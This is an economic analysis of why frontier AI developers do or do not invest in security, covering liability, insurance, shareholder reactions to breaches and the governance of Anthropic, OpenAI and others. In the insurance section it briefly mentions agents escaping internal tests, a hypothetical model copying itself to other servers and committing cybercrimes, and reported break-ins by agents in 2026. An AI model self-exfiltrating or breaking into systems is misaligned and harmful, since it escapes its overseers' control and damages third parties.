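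However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data. A patient injured because an attack disabled a hospital could bring a claim, but the hospital couldn't claim for its computers. Copying someone's files does not destroy them, so an ordinary leak falls outside the directive. (European data protection law gives people a separate claim for that.)

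The directive also seems a poor fit for the two failures that worry outsiders most, the escape of an agent from an internal test and the theft of an unreleased model. A maker is normally liable only for products it has put on the market, and it has hardly put either of these there. The directive should make developers more careful about defects in what they sell, but it gives them little extra reason to guard what they keep in-house.

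### What insurance covers

Insurance spreads the cost of a failure, and it may also affect how careful a developer is. According to Trout, three types of business policy could cover developers for some AI accidents: those for mistakes in technology services, those for injury and physical damage, and those for cyber incidents. Few such policies mentioned AI explicitly in 2025. But insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false statements by a chatbot, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

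By late 2025, a growing number of insurers had added AI exclusions to their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Trout thinks existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer might well argue that a foreign state's attack on a developer was a war-like act. Policies also cap the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic accidents from advanced AI.

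CBS News reports that Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its 2026 prospectus. It said it might be unable to insure itself adequately, and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Prospectuses usually list every risk the company can think of, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects such an incident. But Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reached much the same view in research that his employer did not fund. He estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance.

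A rich developer without insurance must pay for its own accidents, which gives it a strong reason to prevent them. A lack of insurance therefore does not necessarily make a developer careless. It does more harm when the developer can't pay, because victims then go without compensation.

### When an insurer makes a company safer

Suppose a start-up with $2 billion in assets faces a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $20 billion. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million. It would therefore reject a $50 million measure that halves the risk, because the measure would save it only $10 million.

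Now suppose it has to insure the full amount. A fair premium is $200 million a year. If the insurer can see that the measure is in place and cuts the premium to $100 million, the start-up saves $100 million and buys the measure. But if the insurer can't tell, the premium stays the same and the start-up saves nothing, so it has even less reason to buy the measure than it had without insurance.

In this example, a government might have to make insurance compulsory, because no start-up would choose to pay $200 million to remove a risk that costs it $20 million. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take too little care when they cannot pay for the damage they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help.

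Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it fixes a problem, leave it to pay the first part of any loss, or fund research into safer technology. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But in other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

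Trout thinks that whether insurers do more good than harm depends on the type of company, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is structured. He thinks they could do the most good with large, rare accidents that hurt people who are not customers. In 2025 he gave the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during a test and commits several major cybercrimes. The break-ins by agents in 2026 were a milder version of this.

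He proposes a single specialised insurer for frontier AI, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. Governments would require the major developers to buy catastrophe cover and bar them from using an insurer of their own. A single insurer would not have to underprice its cover to beat competitors, and it would benefit from its own safety research. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so would want them to be careful.

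That last advantage may be hard to realise. To judge a developer's security, an insurer would have to learn its weaknesses, and developers might not want to share these with a body they own jointly with their rivals. If a single insurer covered every developer, a mistake in judging the risk would also affect them all. Most importantly, insurance only transfers liability that already exists. If people harmed by a stolen model can't prove that it caused their losses, the developer owes them nothing, and no insurer will charge the developer for that risk.

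### Whether the developers could pay

In earlier work, Trout had argued that the main distortion in frontier AI was that developers might be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owed). Gabriel Weil, who writes on AI and liability law, had argued much the same. In 2025 Trout tested the idea by asking which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion. On that year's figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups plausibly could not. He thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money, but he was unsure about OpenAI, which would probably have to raise it from investors who might prefer to leave.

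By mid-2026, Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $20 billion liability would be about 15 per cent of that. It has also made very large commitments to its suppliers, but a liability of that size no longer looks large enough to put it out of business.

Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover, but a catastrophe could cost far more. If a stolen model contributed to a $1 trillion disaster, a developer able to pay $130 billion could cover 13 per cent of the damage, and another $20 billion from insurance would raise that only to 15 per cent. The large developers could therefore pay for a bad accident, but they could still be judgment-proof in the kind of catastrophe that critics fear most.

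Trout was surprised to conclude that other distortions probably matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on overconfident founders who underestimate rare dangers. Safety research is also expensive upfront, and much of its benefit goes to competitors. A disaster at one developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power's, but each developer considers only its own share of that damage.

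His evidence for neglect is mostly about safety research. Developers had reportedly rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and 70 per cent of machine-learning experts in one survey wanted safety research given higher priority. Neither fact shows how well a company guards its models. The argument about shared benefits is also weaker for security, because a developer keeps much of the benefit of protecting its own weights. The race for market share could affect security more directly, because rivals can catch up while a developer works on tighter access rules.

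## Investors, managers and owners: evidence from ordinary companies

Shareholders can also penalize a company for weak security. Selling their shares can lower the price, which makes managers poorer and new capital more expensive. Nearly all measurements of this effect come from ordinary listed companies in the United States, such as retailers, banks and manufacturers, and most concern stolen personal data.

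### How researchers measure investors' reaction

An event study measures how far a share price moved around an announcement, beyond what the market's movement explains. The researcher uses several months of ordinary trading to work out how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose it tends to rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. If the market gains 0.5 per cent on the day the company announces a breach, the share should gain 0.6 per cent. If the share falls 0.3 per cent, the "abnormal return" is −0.9 per cent. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days and averages them across many companies, so that the effects of unrelated news about each company roughly cancel out.

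The method depends on knowing when investors learned of the breach. If traders heard rumours a week before the announcement, part of the fall in the share price came before the days the researcher examines. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* warns that companies may have reason to manipulate information about an incident to delay announcing it.

### What a breach costs shareholders

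*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which outsiders hacked a company and took personal information. Notification laws make such cases harder to hide. The paper covers 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017, and measures the share price reaction to 165 of them. From the day before the announcement to the day after, the shares fell by an average of 0.84 per cent relative to expectations, and the median fall was about 0.5 per cent. When the hackers took financial information, such as card or social security numbers, the average fall was 1.09 per cent. When they took only other personal details, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

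The attacked companies were worth $59 billion on average. An earlier version of the work, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2018), therefore put the average loss at $495 million per attack. A company's incentive to prevent attacks is smaller than that, because it has to multiply the loss by the chance of being attacked. If that chance is 2 per cent a year, shareholders' expected loss is about $10 million a year, and a measure that halves the chance is worth about $5 million a year to them, which might pay for twenty engineers.

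The cost of dealing with an attack accounts for little of the market value a company loses. Kamiya and colleagues studied 75 attacks that were followed by a fall in the share price and added up what the companies paid for investigations, repairs, lawsuits and fines. These costs came to only about 1 per cent of the lost market value. The comparison exaggerates the gap between costs and losses, because it leaves out every attack after which the shares rose, and the researchers had cost figures for only 21 of the 75. In those 21 cases, the costs were still less than 7 per cent of the loss.

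Lost business probably explains some of the rest. After attacks that exposed financial information, sales growth was about three percentage points lower over the next three years than at similar companies, and credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch. Investors also seem to have learned about the company's risk from the attack. In the researchers' model, an attack does not damage a company's reputation if everybody already knows its true risk.

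A company's share price can fall after a hack even if investors had judged the overall danger correctly. If they know that one company in ten is careless but not which one, they can price all ten correctly on average and still mark down the one that a hack reveals to be careless.

The pressure reaches managers to some extent. After an attack, the share of the chief executive's pay that came from bonuses fell by five percentage points, although total pay did not clearly change. Boards also became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk explicitly.

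A few breaches cost far more than the average. Two months after Equifax announced its 2017 breach, its shares were almost a quarter below their price before the announcement. In December 2013 the retailer Target announced a breach that turned out to have exposed the details of nearly 70 million customers, and its shares fell 2.2 per cent in a day, reducing its market value by $890 million. Its operating profit over the next four quarters was $1.59 billion lower than over the previous four. The breach wasn't the only cause, because Target was also losing money on its new stores in Canada.

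Other event studies give different estimates of the typical effect. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) cites a 2019 review that put the short-term loss at about 0.3 per cent, apart from a few catastrophic cases. Some studies found no reaction, and a few found that shares rose. The typical fall seems most likely to be between 0.3 and 1 per cent.

### How long the damage lasts

A three-day fall in a company's share price might reverse within a month. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, compared 58 large US companies that had their first confirmed breach between 2004 and 2019 with 111 similar companies. On the day after the announcement, the breached companies' returns were 0.88 percentage points lower than the other companies'. Tosun found no effect on market value one, three or five years later.

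However, a test this small could miss a lasting loss. A share's annual return can easily differ by 30 percentage points from what the market's movement would predict, for reasons unrelated to security. Averaging over 58 companies reduces that noise to about four points, which is still enough to hide a real loss of 5 per cent. The noise over a single day is much smaller, so the immediate fall is clear.

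A commercial study reports a loss of about that size. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, the advisory group ISS STOXX examined 176 incidents at US companies from 2022 to 2024 and found that the companies lagged the market by about 5 per cent on average. But more than half of the incidents were in finance and health care. If those industries lagged the market for other reasons, the incidents would not account for the whole gap.

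Companies' accounts are not affected by investors' changing moods. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) covers 338 incidents at US listed companies between 2014 and 2025. It compares each affected company with a similar one in the same industry, from four quarters before the incident to four quarters after. Two quarters after the incident, liabilities and overheads such as sales and administration were each about 7 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. A company with overheads of $500 million a quarter would be spending about $35 million more that quarter.

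These averages combine two different patterns. After data breaches, companies took on more liabilities and invested more. A year later their liabilities were still about 13 per cent higher, but there was no lasting fall in their operating profit. After ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, liabilities hardly changed, but operating profit fell in the third and fourth quarters. The pattern for data breaches fits fairly well with Tosun's finding that share prices recover.

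Mutallimov and colleagues tested many items in the accounts, so a few of the changes may be due to chance, and their paper has not yet appeared in a journal. Some of the additional spending buys security that the company lacked. If that security is worth its cost, the company had probably been spending too little even by its own standard, though it may now be spending too much if the board panicked.

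### Rewards for telling investors

Investors might also reward a careful company before anything goes wrong, but only if they know it is careful. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* covers 1,933 listed companies from 2006 to 2018. Those that told investors about their security spending could borrow and raise money from shareholders more cheaply afterwards. A company with $20 billion of capital would save $20 million a year if its cost of capital fell by just a tenth of a percentage point.

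Well-run companies may both disclose more and pay less for capital, so a simple comparison would prove little. The researchers therefore looked at companies that had received letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asking about their filings. Such a letter can prompt a company to disclose more without anything else about it changing. The SEC does not pick companies at random, so this isn't a perfect experiment, but the result also held when the researchers used breaches at similar companies instead.

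The benefit was larger when the company wrote something specific and when more analysts followed the company. It was also larger when the company actually spent more on security, which suggests that investors were rewarding more than what the company wrote.

Most companies nevertheless say little about their security spending. If hackers break in later, customers who sue could quote a disclosure as proof that the company spent too little. Shareholders might think that the spending is wasteful, or that it means the company is in trouble. But if investors charge every silent company for the average risk, a careful company that stays silent pays for risks that less careful companies take. Frontier developers, which don't seem to publish their security budgets, may be giving up some of the reward for disclosure.

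Some investors respond to cyber risk by selling their shares. Klement's *Investors are learning to deal with cyber risks* describes a study of what institutions such as pension funds do when a company's estimated chance of a successful attack rises from 0.4 to 2 per cent. In 2007–2012 they sold shares equal to about 1.5 per cent of the company, and in 2013–2017 about 3.5 per cent. Selling punishes managers by lowering the share price, but it also removes shareholders who might have pressed them to improve security.

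### What an accurate share price leaves out

A share price is an estimate of what shareholders will receive, so it includes a company's private loss from a failure but not the external loss, however well informed investors are.

Suppose a leak would cost shareholders $500 million and strangers $2 billion, and a $15 million measure would lower the chance of a leak by two percentage points. The measure is worth $10 million to shareholders and $50 million to shareholders and strangers combined. Investors who knew this would value the company at $5 million more if it declined the measure. Better information about security would make this calculation more exact but wouldn't change the result. Harm to strangers affects the company's share price only if it costs the company money through damages, fines, lost customers or new laws.

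Shareholders' losses can still be large enough to give a company a strong reason to protect other people. If a leak exposes ten million people and costs each of them $20, their total loss is $200 million, well below the $495 million that the average attack cost shareholders. The company might even spend more on security than is best for society, because a customer who moves to a rival is a loss to the company but not to the economy. Kamiya and colleagues' evidence is therefore fairly good support for relying on the market to prevent ordinary leaks, but not for relying on it where the harm to strangers is many times the company's own loss.

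### Owners who plan to sell

Investor horizon is how long an owner expects to keep a share. If a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion, its expected loss is $20 million a year, or about $200 million over ten years. An owner who sells after three years bears about $60 million of that if buyers can't see the risk. If the sale price reflects half of the remaining $140 million, the owner bears about $130 million in total.

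| Owner sells after | Buyers see none of the risk | Buyers see half | Buyers see all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $20 million | $110 million | $200 million |
| 3 years | $60 million | $130 million | $200 million |
| 7 years | $140 million | $170 million | $200 million |
| 10 years | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

(These figures ignore the discounting of delayed losses.)

If a measure costing $100 million would eliminate the risk, an owner who never sells should pay for it. The three-year owner should too, as long as the sale price reflects at least 29 per cent of the remaining risk. A short horizon therefore does harm only when buyers are badly informed, which is another reason disclosure matters.

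Buyers sometimes learn of a breach before a sale is complete. Verizon cut its offer for the Internet company Yahoo by $350 million after Yahoo announced a breach of more than a billion accounts, so Yahoo's owners paid for the breach. If it had come to light a year later, after the sale, Verizon would have borne most of the loss.

An owner's patience helps outsiders much less than it helps the company. If the same failure would also cost outsiders $9 billion, the total expected loss is $2 billion. Replacing a three-year owner with a permanent one raises the expected loss the owner counts from as little as $60 million to $200 million, but the owner still doesn't count the other $1.8 billion, which falls on outsiders.

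### Managers who cut spending to meet a target

Even if a company's owner is patient, its managers may sacrifice long-term value to raise short-term profit, which economists call managerial myopia. For example, a manager who expects to miss a quarterly profit target by $2 million can cancel $2 million of training and software. Profit improves at once, and the company may not suffer the consequences for years.

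In *The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied US companies from 2005 to 2017. They could not observe managers' motives, so they looked for unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as research, staff training and software, which managers can postpone without stopping the business. Accounting researchers usually identify such cuts by predicting a company's normal spending from its sales and industry, and treating a shortfall as abnormal.

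Companies that made larger spending cuts were more likely to suffer a data breach, and the link came mostly from companies that seemed to be cutting to reach a short-term earnings target. A company in trouble might also cut spending and have breaches for other reasons, such as old computers or angry former employees, but trouble alone does not easily explain why the link was concentrated in companies that seemed to be cutting to reach a target.

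The link was also stronger where managers had more to gain from a good quarter, either because their pay depended more on the near-term share price or because the price reacted strongly to earnings. It was stronger too at companies with few large institutional shareholders, who might have restrained the managers. All this fits the theory. The link was also stronger at companies with a large market share, which fits less well with the idea that competition makes managers cut corners, but such companies may simply attract more hackers.

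When a company announced a breach, other companies in its industry seemed to increase their discretionary spending. Their managers may have realised they had underestimated the risk, or the news may have made the expense easier to justify to shareholders.

The main weakness of Chen and colleagues' evidence is that they did not measure security spending itself. A manager who cuts research and training may leave the security team alone but run the rest of the company badly. Their sample also includes only discovered breaches. A company that cuts monitoring may notice fewer of its own breaches, so the real link may be stronger than the measured one.

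In Chong's *Interim dollar gains, cybersecurity pains*, Zhang Liandong, one of the researchers, suggests making managers wait longer before they can sell their shares and tying bonuses to security. He also approves of the Singapore Exchange's decision to stop requiring quarterly earnings reports. These measures might well make managers less short-sighted and bring their decisions closer to what is best for the company in the long run. That is still not the same as what is best for the public.

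### Employees as owners

Employees see security lapses that managers miss, such as a colleague who shares a password or copies files to a laptop. In *From Shares to Shields*, Karimi (2024) asks whether owning part of the company makes employees more careful. The paper, written for the academic job market and not peer reviewed, covers US companies with employee stock ownership plans. These are retirement plans that hold the employer's shares, which workers can't sell until they leave or retire.

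Companies where a larger proportion of current employees belonged to the share plan were less likely to have a data breach. The value of shares per employee made no clear difference once Karimi took that proportion into account. The average holding was worth about $130,000, so a typical fall in share price after a breach would cost the average member about $1,000. Karimi's explanation is that employees who own shares keep an eye on one another, and that this works better when there are more of them. The effect was weaker at larger companies, which have more outside contractors and suppliers.

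But companies with low staff turnover may have both more members in their plans and fewer breaches. New employees often have to wait before they can join a plan, so a company with high turnover will have fewer members. It will also have more newcomers who don't know the rules and more departing staff whose logins it needs to cancel.

Karimi also found that, after the first notable breach in an industry, other companies in it increased the proportion of employees in their share ownership plans by three to four percentage points. That might mean companies use share ownership as a defence. If so, companies that had themselves been breached should have had even more reason to use it. They did increase membership, but the effect disappeared once Karimi allowed for conditions in their industry and local labour market.

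### Institutions, families and unlisted companies

The evidence on large institutional shareholders is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that myopic cuts were less closely linked to breaches at companies where institutions held large blocks of shares. Kamiya and colleagues found that companies with more institutional block ownership were slightly more likely to be hacked. These results are compatible, because institutions may restrain managers who want to cut spending and also prefer the prominent companies that hackers tend to target. Neither result shows that institutions make a company spend more on security.

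Institutional shareholders may also influence how companies treat careless suppliers. Zengin-Karaibrahimoglu and Schaffner (2025), in *Corporate ownership price and institutional investors' leverage of cybersecurity incidents*, studied the British clients of a Big Four accounting firm that had suffered a data breach. Before the breach, the firm charged more than its rivals for audits. Afterwards it lost this premium, especially with clients that had large institutional shareholders. The study covers one breach at one firm, so other events at the firm around that time could have contributed to the loss.

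A controlling family has a long horizon if it means to pass the company on to its children, and it can overrule a manager who wants to cut security to improve one quarter's results. But if the family dislikes outside advice or underestimates hackers, there may be nobody who can overrule it. So even in theory, family control could either raise or lower spending on security.

Unlisted companies don't face the pressure of quarterly earnings, but they also have no share price to fall after a breach. They are hard to compare with listed companies because researchers usually rely on share prices and public filings, which unlisted companies mostly don't have. *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches* (2024), a review of 203 empirical studies, also describes the field as divided by barriers between academic disciplines. Researchers who study one kind of owner may therefore miss findings about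 another.

### Private equity and venture capital

Private-equity funds buy companies, run them for several years and then sell them, much like the three-year owner in the example. They usually have enough control to impose security measures, and they need to satisfy a buyer when they sell.

The available figures on what private-equity owners do about security come mostly from firms that sell services to them. Help Net Security's *Cyber risk is becoming a hold-period problem for private equity firms* reports a survey of 325 people who oversee technology and security for private-equity funds. Of these, 80 per cent said cyber risk had disrupted their companies in the past year. Among firms managing more than $25 billion, 55 per cent said they enforced a formal minimum security standard at every company they owned, compared with 12 per cent of smaller firms. Eight per cent of respondents said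 cyber problems discovered before an investment had lowered the price.

Kroll, which commissioned the survey in December 2025, sells advice on this risk, so it benefits if funds worry about it. The respondents were also describing their own work. Another industry survey, in Risk & Insurance's *Private Equity Firms Step Up Cyber Vigilance Amid Rising Threats*, found that 95 per cent of private-equity firms required basic technical controls at the companies they owned. The surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because a firm could require a second factor at login without having a formal standard for everything. But they give such different impressions that neither is a reliable guide to what the companies do.

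Venture-capital funds, which buy minority stakes in young companies, are closer to the investors who financed the AI start-ups. The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) reports that venture funds have weaker outer defences on average than private-equity firms, and that the same was true of the companies they invest in where it looked more closely. It argues that this is especially dangerous for young companies with valuable technology, including AI companies, because foreign states want to steal that technology. The comparison is plausible, but a young company would probably have weaker defences whoever owned it. None of these reports compares similar companies under different owners, so they can't show that the owner made the difference.

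### Funds that own the whole market

Some investors might care about harm to other companies because they own shares in those companies too. An index fund that holds shares in every listed company gains nothing if one of them saves money on security and hackers damage the others as a result. Supporters of this argument call such a fund a universal owner.

A hypothetical fund owns 5 per cent of every listed company. A security measure would cost one of these companies $50 million and reduce its expected loss by $20 million, so the company's managers would refuse it. But the measure would also reduce other listed companies' expected losses by $300 million. The fund would lose $1.5 million on the first company and gain $15 million on the rest, so it should press for the measure.

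Some evidence suggests that a breach at one company affects other companies' shareholders. Kamiya and colleagues found that the shares of other companies in the same industry fell by 0.37 per cent over three days. If those companies were together worth ten times as much as the attacked company, their shareholders would lose more than four times as much as its shareholders did. But much of this fall probably reflects investors learning that the whole industry is more vulnerable than they thought, rather than damage from the attack, and preventing that one attack would have left the vulnerability in place.

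Critics doubt that universal owners would act on this interest. A fund that charges 0.05 per cent a year would earn less than $7,000 annually from the additional $13.5 million in the example. That would not pay for an expert to find out which measures a company needs, and rival funds would share the benefit without contributing. The company's managers also owe duties to all its shareholders, including those who own no shares in other companies and would lose money. And an investor who owns shares in every competitor may prefer them not to compete on price, so giving such investors more influence could harm customers.

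The fund's interest is also narrower than the public's. It does not own public hospitals, households or most small businesses, so it would ignore harm to them unless that harm spread through the economy. The argument is most convincing for a disaster large enough to reduce the value of nearly every listed company, because a fund could not avoid the loss by selling one company's shares and buying another's. However, the likelihood of such disasters is the hardest to estimate, and a fund's staff would struggle to say how much a company should spend to prevent one.

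### How far this applies to AI developers

Leaks of customer data are the closest match. Consumers in the older studies mostly did nothing after a company told them about a breach, but a developer's business customers might react more strongly.

Theft of model weights is very different from the attacks in event studies, all of which became public. Weights aren't personal information, so the notification laws behind Kamiya and colleagues' sample don't normally cover their theft. A listed US company must report a security incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, and Anthropic has been listed since November 2026. But if the company never notices the theft, it has nothing to report, and the theft doesn't affect its share price.

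A publicly known theft of model weights might cost shareholders far more than 1 per cent of their shares' value, since weights are among a developer's most valuable assets. Equifax, whose business depended on the kind of data stolen from it, is probably a better comparison than the average retailer. But shareholders would mostly react to lost revenue and new competitors, and a theft by a foreign intelligence service might lead to neither.

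The event studies cover only attacks in which the company was a victim, so they offer no direct estimate of how investors would respond if a developer's AI agent broke into someone else's systems. Lawsuits and new regulation could hurt the developer's share price, but its customers may have lost nothing and so have little reason to leave.

Chen and colleagues' result also needs some adjustment for Anthropic. The company made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, and because it is growing fast, its investors probably care more about its next model than about this quarter's profit. A manager under that pressure might postpone tighter access rules to meet a launch date. This would be much like cutting training to meet an earnings target, but it would not show up in a search for unusual spending cuts, because the company's total spending would still be rising.

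AI developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares, which might encourage the watchfulness that Karimi describes. An engineer whose savings depend on the company has reason to report a colleague who copies weights to a laptop, but less reason to complain about a shortcut that endangers only strangers, particularly if it speeds up the next model's release and raises the value of those savings.

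## Who controls the frontier developers, and what that does for security

Most frontier developers have a controlling owner, a person or body with enough votes to decide who runs the company, whatever share of the profits it holds. Outside shareholders in these companies could not change security spending even if they all agreed to. Managers normally set the security budget and directors approve it, so a controlling owner influences it mainly by choosing the managers and directors.

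| Developer | Who has the deciding votes | Who has rights to the profits | Directors' legal duty | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its seven founders on general matters; a trust for four of the seven board seats | Shareholders, including the founders (about 10 per cent), Google and Amazon | Balance shareholders' interests with those of people affected and a stated public benefit | The board, most of which the trust elects |
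| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | The same balance, except that only the mission counts on safety and security | The board, which the foundation appoints |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through the parent company Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders | The ordinary duty to the company and its shareholders | Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's head, and its board can replace Alphabet's |
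| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's shareholders; Zuckerberg owns less than 15 per cent | The ordinary duty | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | The ordinary duty | SpaceX's board, though probably not against Musk's wishes |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | Liang and a few associates | Chinese company law, and a duty to assist state intelligence work | Liang, who holds the post himself |

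Anthropic's entry is based on its 2026 prospectus, OpenAI's on its October 2025 restructuring, Alphabet's on 2025 shareholder filings, and DeepSeek's on company records from early 2025. Later investments may have changed the exact stakes.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

The public buys Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. On general matters, all Class A shares together have 49.9 per cent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A single Class F share, which the founders hold through a company called Founder LLC, carries the other 50.1 per cent. This split stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues.

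Each founder who is still at Anthropic has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder, including the other three founders. They can defeat any shareholder proposal, and they choose three of the seven directors.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors through a single Class T share. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. (thezvi cautions that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the rest, so the trust's majority may be less secure than the count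 suggests.)

The founders can overrule the trust, but only with the employees' support. Employees vote through Class E shares, which pay nothing and count only on special matters. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

Founder control ends once most of the founders have left. The Class F and Class E shares then expire, while the trust keeps electing most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will also be split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. In any one year, outside investors could then replace only some of the directors they elect. That should deter a hostile takeover, but it would also slow the removal of directors who had neglected security. This is probably a long way off, since thezvi expects the founders to keep control past the time when Anthropic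 expects AI to transform the world.

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which carry no general voting rights but become ordinary Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The Tech Portal values each company's stake at more than $100 billion at the offer price. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing, and Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses all the capacity. Suppliers that large have influence even without a vote, but they have no obvious reason to want weaker security at a company they partly own.

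Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in November 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is known for work on computer security. thezvi makes a related criticism of the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. But the directors could hire experts, and a security budget is partly a question of governance.

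### OpenAI's foundation

A board that controls a developer can still be unable to enforce its decisions, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its controlling nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, a rule Altman had helped to design. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

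The dispute was not about security, and the board had given little explanation for a drastic step. A board that ordered tighter access rules would be unlikely to provoke the same revolt. But if it ordered a long halt to training, staff and investors might have as much to lose as they did in 2023.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, which runs the business. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. After the reorganisation, the foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation controls the company despite owning a minority stake, because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them at any time.

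The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

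On paper, this goes further than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, but the directors who apply it were largely overseeing themselves when the new structure took effect. Every foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed to add, within a year, at least one more director who sat only on the foundation's board. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but that matters least for a model OpenAI keeps in-house, where a spy could steal it or its agents could escape from a test.

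OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. By early October, Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead while safety risks were growing (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*). By late November, it planned to list in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If the foundation keeps its right to appoint directors, the new shareholders will have little direct say over security.

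### The four under ordinary company law

Page and Brin have just over half of Alphabet's votes but a much smaller share of its profits, because their shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet ultimately decides DeepMind's security budget. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. Still, DeepMind can draw on the defences of a very rich company that has protected valuable data for decades.

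Zuckerberg controls Meta in much the same way, through shares with extra votes. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that he and Meta's other directors had wrongly ignored the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that one company. An index fund that wanted Meta to spend more on security to protect the fund's other holdings would therefore have no legal claim, and Zuckerberg could outvote it.

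SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026 and went public in June with supervoting shares for Musk. xAI had been a public benefit corporation too, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. A founder who controls a company can apparently drop the status, and the duty that comes with it, quite easily unless someone else has to consent.

According to company records from early 2025, Liang owned about 84 per cent of DeepSeek, and people connected with his hedge fund owned the rest. He could spend whatever he liked on security without persuading anybody. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so guarding those weights after release would be pointless. Chinese law also requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, which limits Liang's ability to keep the company's secrets from them.

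### What control protects

The argument for founder control is that it could prevent cuts like those in the previous section, where managers reduced spending to meet a quarterly target. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes such shares as a way to protect founders from shareholder pressure. If an investment fund bought a tenth of Anthropic's Class A shares and persuaded every other outside shareholder to demand a smaller security budget, they would still lose, because the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes. The fund also couldn't buy the company over the founders' objections and make the cuts itself.

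The protection is limited because shareholders seldom vote on anything as detailed as a security budget. They usually put pressure on managers by selling shares, which a special class of share can't prevent. When the price falls, engineers who hold shares also become poorer and find competitors' offers more attractive. Anthropic let employees other than founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading, so the price matters to them immediately.

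Founders who control their companies still have more time to recover from a fall in the share price. An ordinary chief executive who delayed a model to improve security might be fired after the shares fell by a fifth, before the delay had shown any benefit. At Anthropic, disappointed investors cannot remove the chief executive as long as the trust supports the delay.

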